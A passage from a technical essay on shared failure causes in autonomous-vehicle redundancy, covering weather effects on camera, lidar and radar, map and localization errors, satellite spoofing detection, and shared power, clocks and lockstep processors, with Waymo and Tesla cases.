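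Waymo has not published an error correlation between its Driver and its Critic, so the size of the problem is unknown. The school-bus defect of August 2025 got past the company's checks and into the fleet, but that could have happened without a shared blind spot if the tests contained too few school buses. Waymo could measure the problem directly by collecting driving mistakes that came to light through collisions, police citations or passengers' complaints, and counting how many the Critic had flagged without that information. It could then compare this detection rate with the Critic's rate on mistakes that engineers had planted at random. A much lower rate for the Driver's real mistakes would suggest that the two systems share blind spots.

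## Weather and light that degrade cameras, lidar and radar together

Bad weather can degrade two or three of a car's sensors within the same few minutes, even though they rely on different physics, because they all work through the same air and often through covers that collect dirt on the same journey. Cao and colleagues compared camera and lidar errors without separating good weather from bad.

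### How the three sensors work

A camera forms an image from light that the scene reflects or emits. The image contains colour, writing and fine detail, but software has to estimate distances from it. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses, usually infrared, and needs no daylight. Car radar usually works at 77 to 79 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Its echoes give an object's distance and direction, and usually its speed.

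### Fog

Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. Radar waves are so much longer that they pass with almost no loss. The wavelengths of visible light and lidar are about as small as the droplets or smaller, so fog scatters both strongly. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use two standard formulas to add fog to simulated camera and lidar data. For an object at distance d,

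camera contrast remaining = e^(−αd)

lidar echo remaining = e^(−2αd)

The coefficient α rises with fog density. The exponent is twice as large for lidar because the pulse crosses the fog in both directions. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. The table shows the results of the formulas for the three fog densities in the dataset.

| Visibility | Camera contrast at 50 m | Lidar echo at 50 m | Camera contrast at 100 m | Lidar echo at 100 m |
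|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 41% | 17% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

These figures are signal strengths, not detection rates. A lidar may still detect a reflective number plate after it has lost a pedestrian in dark clothing. If the light scattered back by the fog is stronger than the weakened echo from an object, the lidar records a false point closer to the car than the object is. Both formulas contain the same α, so a denser patch of fog weakens the camera and lidar signals at once.

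Detection can drop sharply even in fairly moderate fog. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a detector of small drones at a series of fog levels. The share of drones it found fell from 92% in clear air to 38% at the third level, and about 70% of the total loss in accuracy had occurred by then. It located the drones it still found about as precisely as before, so a monitor that checked only the quality of reported detections would have shown little change. Cars are larger and closer than drones, so the percentages don't apply to driving, but a test that compares only clear air with thick fog could miss a similar early drop.

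*Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that one type of simulated strong fog reduced the accuracy of lidar car detection by about 10%. The loss depends on the assumed droplet sizes, so simulations with the same visibility can give different results.

### Rain, snow and spray

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, which is large enough to weaken radar as well. The International Telecommunication Union publishes a formula for the loss in decibels per kilometre, kRᵃ, where R is the rainfall rate and k and a depend mainly on the radio frequency. With its coefficients for 80 gigahertz, heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour weakens the signal by about 12 decibels per kilometre. The echo from an object 100 metres away is then a little under 60% as strong as in dry weather, a loss that a radar can usually tolerate. Rain also reflects some of the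 signal back, and this clutter can obscure a weak target.

Rain degrades cameras and lidar more than radar. Drops on a camera's cover blur or hide parts of the image. Rain weakens lidar pulses on the way out and back, and a film of water on the road can remove the echoes from the road surface.

Falling snow scatters light, and snow that settles on the car can block every kind of sensor. K-Radar is a public dataset of 58 drives that deliberately includes bad weather. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the drives by how much of the camera image was usable. The view was clear in 21 drives and partly blocked in 28. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog hid the whole image. Lidar and radar also returned fewer points in severe weather, sometimes only a few from a whole vehicle.

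Tyre spray from a lorry ahead hides the vehicle that the car most needs to track, can produce false lidar points, and then coats the forward sensors. Radar usually gets through the spray, but a thick film of water on the radar's cover weakens its signal too.

### Sun, darkness and dirt

Combining different types of sensor helps most in low sun and darkness. Glare can wash out the image from every forward camera, but it does not affect radar. Lidar loses little, although direct sunlight can add noise to its detector. In darkness, cameras depend on headlights and street lamps, while radar and lidar emit their own signals.

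Mud or ice on a lidar's window blocks part of its field of view, and contamination on a radar's cover absorbs part of the signal. Slush from a passing lorry can hit all the forward sensors at once, so the car needs heaters, wipers or washers that do not share a pump or a fluid tank.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Degraded together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Strongly degraded | Strongly degraded | Sound | Two |
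| Heavy rain | Degraded | Degraded | Slightly weakened | Three, radar least |
| Snow | Degraded | Degraded | Weakened if snow settles on the cover | Two or three |
| Road spray | Degraded | Degraded, with false points | Mostly sound until the cover is wet | Two or three |
| Low sun | Strongly degraded | Mostly sound | Sound | One |
| Darkness | Degraded | Sound | Sound | One |
| Dirt or ice | Partly or fully blocked | Partly or fully blocked | Weakened | Up to three |

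The most systematic catalogue of these effects, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Davide Possenti and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, November 2026), lists rain, snow, airborne dust and dirty covers as problems for cameras, lidar and radar alike. Possenti and colleagues still consider it fairly safe to treat sensors as independent in isolated environmental conditions. Their example, sunlight that blinds a camera while radar keeps measuring distance, is valid but is one of the easiest cases.

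### What radar cannot supply on its own

A car left with only radar can still measure the distance to a vehicle ahead and brake for it, but it cannot read a traffic light, a sign or a police officer's hand signal. Ordinary car radar also does not detect painted lane markings.

Radar also gives a coarser picture than lidar. The test car behind the Boreas dataset, which Possenti and colleagues use for their examples, has a lidar with a horizontal resolution of 0.2 degrees and a radar with a resolution of 0.9 degrees. At 100 metres, these angles span about 35 centimetres and 1.6 metres. At that range, a pedestrian standing a metre to the side of a parked van may merge with it in the radar data. A radar that measures speed can separate the two only if the pedestrian is moving.

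Radio waves that bounce off a barrier or a tunnel wall can make a vehicle appear on radar where there is none. A camera or lidar can normally show that the space is empty, but in fog both may fail to. The car must then either brake for some false detections or ignore some real objects.

Radar is therefore a useful backup for slowing down or stopping behind another vehicle, but a poor basis for continuing the trip. It may not even be enough to reach a good minimal risk condition, since pulling onto the shoulder requires the car to find the shoulder and confirm that nobody is standing on it.

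### How much fusion recovers

Combining sensors should help in bad weather, because each may provide information that the others have lost, but it can do harm if the combining network doesn't detect that one of its inputs has become useless. Park and colleagues found this when they added a camera to two existing detectors that combined lidar and radar. The camera improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or lowered accuracy. They compared the three sensors with the lidar-radar pair, not with the best single sensor.

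One remedy is a map that rates the reliability of each part of the camera image. Researchers first labelled each training image as clean, mixed or noisy. They then trained a network to compare lidar and radar data with the corresponding parts of the image, expecting a good match in clean images and a poor one in noisy images. The matches served as training labels for the map. On the road, the map reduces the influence of unreliable parts of the image to as little as a fifth.

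This raised average precision, a 100-point score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, by up to 7.4 points across several tests, compared with the lidar and radar detectors alone. The gain does not measure how much of the loss from bad weather the camera offset. On K-Radar, the researchers scored only the detection of ordinary cars in a strip about 13 metres wide and 72 metres long in front of the vehicle, so the results do not measure whether the system would detect a child at the roadside.

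The method also depends on the same camera whose reliability it estimates. Lidar and radar help train the reliability map, but on the road the system calculates the map from camera data alone. An unfamiliar kind of dirt could therefore cause errors in both the object detector and the map.

Panwar and colleagues had more control over the weather because they simulated it. Their dataset, FogDrive, contains 666 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, each 20 seconds long and available in clear air and in three densities of fog. The traffic is identical in all four versions, so any change in detection comes from the fog. Training on several densities worked better than training on one, without needing more data. Training directly on foggy images also worked better than first removing the fog with software, and standard measures of image quality did not reliably predict whether that software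 would improve detection.

Adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density, as expected from the physics. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers left fog effects out of the simulated radar data, a choice they justify by citing measurements. The simulation also leaves out the wet sensor covers and dirty roads that can accompany real fog. The dataset labels only vehicles with four or more wheels, so it can't be used to test whether radar compensates when a camera misses a pedestrian or cyclist.

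### Faults that look like weather, or like nothing at all

Some sensor faults have the same effects as bad weather. An ageing laser shortens a lidar's range, as thin fog does, and a leaking seal lets in moisture that scatters light inside the housing. If the driving system misclassifies such a fault as weather, the car may wait for conditions to improve when it needs a repair.

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" (several causes combined). They also released a program with 94 routines that insert such faults into recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Calibration and software faults are the most troublesome for redundancy because they can leave each sensor appearing to work normally.

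Calibration records where each sensor is and which way it points. Vibration, heat and ageing can shift a sensor gradually, and a knock or a repair can shift it at once. If a lidar turns by one degree, it places an object 100 metres away about 1.7 metres to one side, roughly half a lane. Its picture is still sharp and its distances are still accurate. Comparing its output with a camera's should reveal the shift, unless both are mounted on the same bracket and it has bent. Their outputs would then still match, but both would show the road in the wrong place.

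Timing errors have a similar effect on moving objects. The program can delay camera or lidar data by up to 0.8 seconds and radar data by up to 2 seconds. With a 0.8-second delay, a car crossing at 15 metres per second would appear 12 metres behind its true position. A parked car would still appear in the right place, so a check that used only stationary objects would miss the error.

A frozen frame is an extreme case of delay. If a camera's software fails silently and keeps sending its last good image, the perception software may go on receiving a clear picture of an empty road. Checks on timestamps and frame numbers can catch this unless the faulty software attaches a new timestamp to the old image.

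Combined faults are harder to diagnose than single ones. A worn scanning mechanism and fog can each remove lidar points, and together they produce shifting blind spots that resemble ordinary variation in the scene. The researchers inferred these combinations from single faults, not from field failures, and have not calibrated the program's severity levels against real damaged sensors. Manufacturers can therefore use the catalogue to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often any of these faults will occur.

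### Tesla and reduced visibility

The most prominent investigation of weather and driving software concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which relies on cameras alone. FSD is a driver-assistance system, not an ADS, so a human must supervise it at all times. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and introduced software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility.

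On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall but does not mean a defect has been found. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

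Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the improved detector might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes went uncounted, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search. It planned to examine six more recent incidents.

The case remained open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the degraded-system alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

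The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not the absence of radar. Nobody has shown that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, and nobody can calculate a crash rate for fog and glare without figures for driving in those conditions. The regulator's questions about the visibility detector's training data and classification thresholds suggest that it is a learned classifier that uses camera images. If so, glare that keeps FSD from detecting a vehicle can also keep it from detecting that visibility is poor.

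### Why weather limits depend on the sensors

Companies usually handle bad weather by keeping the ADS from driving in it. They can exclude thick fog or heavy snow from its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads were a temporary limit of this kind. Weather limits prevent trips on which several sensors would fail together, which helps more than a small improvement in any one sensor.

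The company can enforce part of the limit from outside the car, using forecasts, weather stations and reports from other vehicles. These sources don't depend on the car's sensors, but they can miss a fog bank a few hundred metres long and don't show mud on one vehicle's lidar, so the car has to detect both itself.

It also has to detect them early. A car travelling at 90 km/h that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop. If fog limits obstacle detection to 50 metres, the car is already going too fast when it enters the fog. At 50 km/h it would need about 26 metres. Slowing down at the first sign of fog is therefore safer than driving normally up to a threshold and then stopping, particularly if detection deteriorates as early as it did in the drone experiment.

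Comparing different kinds of sensor can help detect fog, which is a likely explanation when radar reports a vehicle that neither the camera nor the lidar can detect. But this check only works when there is an object to detect, because on an empty road the sensors agree in fog just as they do in sunshine. Making the weather detector more sensitive causes false alarms, and braking hard for fog that isn't there is also dangerous. NHTSA asked Tesla about changes meant to reduce such false braking, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

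How well the weather limit works depends on which foggy trips the detector misses. In the earlier fog example, a million trips included 1,000 foggy ones, and both channels failed on about 8 of those. A fog detector that recognises 99% of foggy trips in time to keep the car off the road would miss 10. If those 10 are a random sample of foggy trips, the expected number of double failures falls from 8 to about 0.08. But all 8 could remain if the detector relies on the same degraded data and tends to miss the fog in which both channels fail. A manufacturer relying on a weather limit should therefore measure the detector's success on the trips in which its other sensors failed, because a high average over all foggy trips could come entirely from the easy ones.

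## Maps and localization as a shared input

A high-definition map can back up live sensing because it still shows where the lanes run when fog or snow hides them from the sensors. But a vehicle normally carries only one map, and most of its software uses it. An error in the map, or in the vehicle's estimate of its position on the map, can therefore mislead the main driving system and its backup at the same time.

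### What the map holds and how companies update it

*High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the industry usually expects a high-definition map to be accurate to 10 to 20 centimetres, although no international body officially requires this. The map records lane edges and centre lines, road markings, signs, poles and traffic lights, including those around a corner or beyond sensor range. Waymo (2020) adds speed limits and local details, such as which shopfronts with roller shutters are really driveways.

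Waymo's staff map a new area by driving sensor-equipped vehicles down every street. The company turns the lidar scans into a map, which it tests and sends to the fleet. Survey vehicles are too expensive to revisit every street often, so ordinary vehicles can also report changes. Wijaya and colleagues warn that these reports, though faster, are less reliable than surveys. Waymo's cars upload any differences they detect between the map and the road. In 2020 the mapping team checked only some of these changes before the rest of the fleet received them, so an incorrect change could spread quickly.

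### How a vehicle finds its position on the map

Satellite navigation alone is accurate to between 1 and 5 metres under open sky, which is too coarse for staying in a lane. The vehicle therefore matches its surroundings to the map. *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the lorry developer Bot Auto does this.

The software uses inertial sensors to predict the lorry's new position 100 times a second. Ten times a second, it tests 8,000 candidate positions and headings near the prediction by comparing the lidar scan with two stored maps. One map divides space into 0.8-metre cubes and describes the surfaces in each. The other divides the road into 12.5-centimetre squares and stores how strongly each reflects laser light, which reveals painted markings. The software averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that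 fit the maps better, and combines the result with the inertial prediction. Other systems match camera images to mapped lane lines, signs and poles.

The lorry has four lidars and two inertial units, but the software pools the lidar scans and compares them with the same two maps, both built from the same kind of survey data. The search for the lorry's position also starts from the previous estimate and covers only about half a metre to each side and a metre forwards and backwards. If that starting point is off by more than this, the search area does not include the true position.

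On typical highways the sideways error was about 2 centimetres (root mean square) and never more than 18 centimetres, within the 20-centimetre limit that Bot Auto derives from lane and lorry widths. However, the reference positions in this test also came from matching lidar scans to the company's own map data. The figures therefore measure how accurately the system locates the lorry on the map, and would not reveal an error in the map itself.

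### How one error reaches the main and backup paths

| Function | What it takes from the map | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Lanes and permanent features | The software assigns a detected car to the wrong lane |
| Reading signals | Where each traffic light is and which lane it controls | The car obeys the next lane's light |
| Prediction | Lanes, stop signs, driveways | The car expects another driver to stop at a sign that is gone |
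| Planning | Road edges, speed limits, permitted directions | The path crosses a new kerb |
| Choosing where to stop | Shoulders and road edges | The car pulls over into an obstacle |

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the map makes prediction more accurate by ruling out implausible paths, but also makes it sensitive to localization errors. Cheng and colleagues treat any heading error above 0.3 degrees as a failure, because the software may then match vehicles to the wrong lanes.

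Suppose a map shows an open shoulder where road workers have since put up a barrier. If the main computer fails, the backup may look up the same map entry and steer for the shoulder. Writing the backup's software separately wouldn't help, just as separately written programs all fail when their shared requirement is wrong. An error of one metre in their shared position estimate would shift both computers' paths by a metre. The remaining protection is live obstacle detection, provided it works without the map.

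### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger drove into an alley in Phoenix. The Robot Report describes wooden utility poles lining both sides, level with the road instead of up on a kerb. The car pulled over and hit one at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo submitted, this kind of collision could happen only if four things were true at once:

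- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

In each of the first two conditions, a safeguard failed. A hard edge in the map would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the perception system's output, and a high damage score would have made the car avoid the pole even without the edge. Waymo corrected both by installing new software between 29 May and 3 June and updating the map, work that began on the day of the crash and reached every affected car by 6 June. The recall covered 672 vehicles, the entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

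People disagreed about how much the map was to blame. Waymo told Gizmodo that it was "a mapping and software issue", while NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024) mentions only software in its title. A blog post, *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), argues that there was no mapping error, because the alley's surface was drivable, and that changing the map was only a workaround. The blogger thinks the car recognised the pole, and speculates that it had a setting that made hitting any utility pole acceptable. The recall report leaves the cause blank, but it says that the map updates would make the map meet Waymo's specifications near poles, which suggests that the map of the alley did not meet them.

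If the blogger is right about the setting, the damage score failed at every pole, so the chance of both protections failing was the chance that the map lacked an edge. The two failures would be statistically independent, since the score was wrong whether or not the map had the edge, but the second protection would still have added no protection at poles.

The map may also have hidden the fault. On most streets a kerb separates the poles from the road. If the map recorded the kerb as a hard edge, the car would have stayed away from the poles whatever their damage scores, and ordinary driving would not have exposed a wrong score. This may explain how the fault got through reviews, simulation and road testing, as the blogger asks. The alley had no kerb to record, so the map was likely to lack an edge there, and the car needed a correct score. The evidence therefore fits a dependence on the map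 better than two unrelated lapses, though Waymo has not published enough to settle the question. A company can check for such hidden faults by deleting road edges from the map in simulation and seeing whether perception alone still keeps the car clear of poles.

The car was also pulling over, which an ADS may need to do to reach a minimal risk condition. A car pulling over because of a fault could have hit the same pole.

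### When the road no longer matches the map

To measure how often city streets change, Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, divided six American cities into 30-metre squares and counted permanent changes to lanes and crosswalks over five months. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Austin and Palo Alto. At any moment, a vehicle had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a changed square. If it enters a new square every 30 metres, it would enter a changed one about once every 540 kilometres of city driving.

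A car can look for changes by comparing the map with its sensor data. Lambert and Hays's best network recognised 72% of the changed scenes that were visible to the front camera, but also raised a false alarm in 26% of the unchanged ones. With one check per square, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms for every real change, so the car could not disregard the map at every alarm. Newer networks may do better, but the changes they look for are just as rare. Lambert and Hays leave temporary changes, such as cones and barriers, to the car's object detection, which can also fail, as Waymo's freeway construction recall shows.

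Changes to the road can also make a vehicle lose track of its position. Cheng and colleagues tested three localization systems on 23 difficult stretches of highway in Texas. Apollo, an open-source system that relies mainly on the road's reflectivity, failed on 11, including four of the nine with new road surfaces. Autoware, which matches shapes, failed on four. Bot Auto's system passed all 23, but the company chose the stretches and adapted the other two systems to its lorry.

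Bot Auto's result comes from a form of design diversity, because the system matches both reflectivity and shape. New paint makes the reflectivity map less reliable but does not change the shape of the surroundings, whereas mowing can lower the roadside surface by a metre without affecting the markings. Lorries on both sides can block the view needed for shape matching, but the visible markings still fix the sideways position. The system is not designed for roadworks that change shape and markings together. On one widened road the reflectivity map was already useless, and the lorry relied on the terrain and unchanged structures such as a bridge. Deep snow could be worse, since it can cover the markings and reshape the verge while degrading the lidar.

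Some places give a vehicle little to match against its map, even when nothing has changed. In a long, smooth tunnel, the walls fix its sideways position but look the same all the way along. *LP-LIL* (2026) describes a system that detects this by calculating how firmly the match fixes the position in its weakest direction. It also checks how much of the scan overlaps the map. If the map stops being useful for long enough, the system switches to comparing each scan with recent ones. The vehicle can then keep tracking its motion, but it starts from the last map position considered reliable, so any error in that position carries over.

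### False satellite signals

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. During the war with Iran in March 2026, interference made phones in the United Arab Emirates show their owners at sea or in cities hundreds of kilometres away, according to Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026). The robotaxi operator Autogo began commercial service in Abu Dhabi that month, with a safety officer in each car. Its parent company told The National (2026) that the cars compare satellite positions with camera and lidar data and discard false signals, but it gave no measured errors.

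A jump of hundreds of kilometres is easy to reject, but a slow drift in the reported position is harder to notice. If an attacker moves the position by 5 centimetres a second, each step is hidden in normal satellite error, but the total reaches a metre after 20 seconds. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a method that looks for a growing gap between the movement implied by the satellites and the movement measured on board. The method detected both attacks in one dataset within four measurements.

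*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, points out that attackers can usually control a false position only to within metres, and that combining satellite data with other sensors reduces the effect. It also notes that some vehicles use satellite data to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's motion, so a false signal can disturb both object detection and localization. Bot Auto avoids most of these problems by using satellites only to find its starting position. It made this choice because coverage was patchy.

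### Comparing the error bound with the room in the lane

A vehicle must detect when its position estimate has become too uncertain to use. Aviation developed integrity monitoring for this purpose, and *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) describes the method as spreading to other kinds of sensors. The system continuously calculates a protection level, a bound that the true error should almost never exceed, and compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that is still safe.

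*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) derives alert limits from lane size. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre freeway lane has 75 centimetres on each side, or 72 after an allowance for bends. On narrow local streets with tight bends, only 33 centimetres remain.

For an allowed failure probability of 1 in 100 million per hour, the bound on sideways position error is about 5.73 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed. An error in heading also swings the ends of the car sideways. Reid and colleagues approximate this shift as the car's length times the heading error in radians. For a car 5.8 metres long, that adds 15 centimetres at 1.5 degrees and 5 centimetres at 0.5 degrees. The standard deviations below are illustrative.

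| Situation | Standard deviation | Position bound | Added for heading | Protection level | Alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open freeway | 8 cm | 46 cm | 15 cm | 61 cm | 72 cm |
| Freeway, view partly blocked | 12 cm | 69 cm | 15 cm | 84 cm | 72 cm |
| Narrow local street | 8 cm | 46 cm | 5 cm | 51 cm | 33 cm |

The car can rely on its estimated position only in the first case. In the other two, it may still be perfectly centred, but it cannot be sure enough of that, so it has to slow down or stop. It should not use the doubtful estimate to choose where. A fallback that follows the lane lines it can currently detect, and stops before any obstacle, avoids this problem.

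Integrity monitoring does not protect against a wrong map, because its error bounds describe the car's position relative to the map. If workers repaint a lane 80 centimetres to the left and nobody updates the map, the car can know its map position to within 2 centimetres and still drive over the new line. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reserves half of the total error budget for the map, an allowance that covers small surveying errors but not a moved lane.

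Proving that the bounds hold is also difficult. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) reports bounds that contained the true position throughout its tests on mobile robots. The method assumes that sensor errors stay within known limits. Such tests cannot confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100 million per hour. Reid and colleagues estimate that confirming that rate could take a reasonably sized test fleet decades.

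### Map-reliant and map-light designs

Map-light designs work out the lanes from live sensor data and use at most a simple navigation map for the route. Tesla and the British company Wayve are the best-known makers that favour this approach. Waymo, which uses a map-reliant design, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026). That record shows that a map-reliant service can operate at scale, but the map's contribution is unclear because Waymo's cars also differ from map-light ones in their sensors, software and operating limits.

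More direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who consistently got better prediction results with carefully made maps than with live maps generated during the drive or no map, according to *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026). A live map cannot include a lane hidden behind a lorry, and it can change from one moment to the next. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), a lane divider briefly disappears from the live map, and the planner can no longer decide whether to change lanes or go straight.

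The argument for map-light designs is that maps are expensive to keep current and a wrong map can do harm. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested a network that combines live sensing with a simple navigation map. The network sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors could detect, because the stored map lacked them. When more than 70% of the map's lines were missing, the network did worse than with no map. Randomly removing 10% of the lines during training made it more robust.

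A car that relies little on a stored map avoids stale map entries but depends more on live perception. If the same cameras and neural network detect both the lanes and the other vehicles, glare or a gap in the training data can make the car miss both at once. A stored map helps here because other vehicles recorded it on other days, often in better light.

Several researchers now combine stored maps with live mapping. Because maps go out of date piece by piece, *M3TR* (2024) uses the parts that are still correct as optional input to live mapping. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) trains a network both with and without stored maps so that it does not simply copy their errors. Such a network can still put a correct map in the wrong place, and a small rotation can badly misplace distant parts of the map. *D2HDMap* (2026) therefore adds position and heading errors during training.

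Merging the stored and live maps in one network may improve accuracy, but it leaves the car with a single channel for the road layout. For redundancy, it is better for the main system to use the stored map and for the backup to have enough live perception to stop the car without it. A wrong map entry would then not affect the backup, although the backup could still share the main system's sensors and their blind spots.

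## Shared chips, power, clocks, operating systems and toolchains

Two channels with different sensors, maps and driving software still need electricity, a clock, processors and an operating system, and they often share them. Schorn notes that car designers, unlike aircraft designers, usually have to allow for only one fault at a time, because a car can normally reach a safe state sooner. Shared parts undermine this approach because a single fault in one can disable both channels.

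### Power and physical surroundings

A partial loss of power can be worse than a total loss, which stops the computer in a way a backup can detect. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020), which covers ways to disturb chips on purpose, explains that a lower supply voltage slows the signals in a chip's logic and that the power network spreads the drop across the whole chip. If a signal arrives too late for the clock tick that should capture it, the chip may store a wrong value and keep running. Two computers that share a power supply can fail this way at the same moment.

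Two computers with separate batteries still share a point of failure if both return their current through the same bolt on the car's body. Suppose corrosion gives that joint a resistance of 0.02 ohms, and a steering motor connected to it draws 100 amperes. The voltage across the joint is then 2 volts, so both computers get about 10 volts instead of 12, even though both batteries are fine.

Heat can reach both computers through a shared housing, vibration through a shared bracket, and electromagnetic interference through cables in the same bundle. Separating the computers and their cables helps against all three but requires more wiring. If both computers use the same type of connector, both connectors may still work loose after the same number of bumps.

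Physical causes can also combine with software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, certain combinations of software and hardware could send a reverse current through the car computer's board at power-up, and cold weather made this more likely. The current could short the primary power component, the secondary one or both. Tesla estimated that 2% of the 239,382 recalled vehicles had the defect. The recall was officially for a blank rear-view camera display, but the news site Electrek reported that the fault affected the entire computer.

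Tesla doesn't say in the report whether the secondary component was a backup for the primary. If it was, one cause could destroy both. The short occurred at power-up, so a robotaxi with this fault would probably fail in the depot rather than on the road. Tesla corrected the power-up sequence with a software update.

In an earlier Tesla fault, excess voltage could damage the power steering circuit board in 376,241 cars from 2023. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* describes a software remedy for this fault too. Customers had complained that the steering had become heavier. A driverless car would then need its second steering motor, which might have suffered the same damage if it used the same board and software.

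### Clocks and counters

Driving computers need a common time to combine data from different sensors. Suppose two redundant computers get their time from the same service, and both ignore sensor data more than 0.2 seconds old. If the service jumps forward by half a second while the sensors keep the old time, both computers will reject every camera image and lidar scan.

A backup can avoid this by switching to its own quartz clock when the shared time jumps. Two clocks that are each off by up to 50 parts per million drift apart by at most 6 milliseconds in a minute. A car at 100 km/h travels about 17 centimetres in 6 milliseconds, which is a small enough error for most emergency stops.

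Separate clocks can also fail together if they run the same program. In the Boeing 787, the generator control units contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all have shut off their generators at once. The US aviation regulator ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically, which reset the counters.

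### What lockstep processors catch

Many safety chips in cars contain lockstep processors, in which two cores (the parts that carry out instructions) run the same program while a circuit compares their outputs. If cosmic radiation flips a bit in one core, the outputs will usually differ and the circuit raises an alarm.

When the outputs of two lockstep cores differ, the comparison does not show which core is right. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a braking function that runs every 50 milliseconds and has to decide within 200, which leaves the chip time to repeat the calculation after an alarm. If the fault is permanent, the alarm will recur and another computer has to take over. A lockstep pair is therefore a single channel with good fault detection, although it contains two cores.

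In a group of three cores, two can outvote a faulty third. The chip described in *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) then restores the faulty core from the state of the other two. But according to the paper, radiation can also disturb the circuits that compare and vote.

Lockstep misses design flaws and program errors because both cores have the same circuit and receive the same instructions. In 1994, owners of Intel's Pentium processor learned that missing entries in an internal table made every chip of that design get certain divisions slightly wrong. Two of those processors in lockstep would have produced the same wrong answer.

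A disturbance in a shared clock or power line can also cause identical errors if both cores are in the same state when it arrives. Designers therefore run one core slightly behind the other, so that a brief voltage dip hits them at different points in the program. In SafeLS, the second core receives every input two or three clock cycles late, and the circuit delays the first core's output by the same amount before comparing the two outputs.

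Sarraseca and colleagues write that if one core runs a few cycles behind the other, a fault affecting both cannot produce identical errors. This seems too strong for a disturbance that outlasts the delay. If the voltage stays low, the same slow circuit could fail on the same instruction in both cores, a few cycles apart. Small manufacturing differences between the cores make this less likely but don't rule it out.

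Cores with different designs provide more protection than identical ones. Lockstep more than doubles a core's area and power, according to *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), so chip makers mostly use it for small cores. Driving software also needs large, fast cores. *PEEK* presents an alternative in which a large core runs the program and several small cores repeat short segments of it shortly afterwards to check the results. The method is meant for chance faults, but it should also catch some design flaws in the large core because the small cores have a different internal design.

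*Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) describes a looser arrangement, in which separate processors with their own memory compare results less often. Detection may be slower and the extra memory costs money, but this arrangement allows the processors and their software to differ. According to the paper, single-chip lockstep is popular with carmakers, who are very sensitive to cost.

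### Silent errors in large fleets of processors

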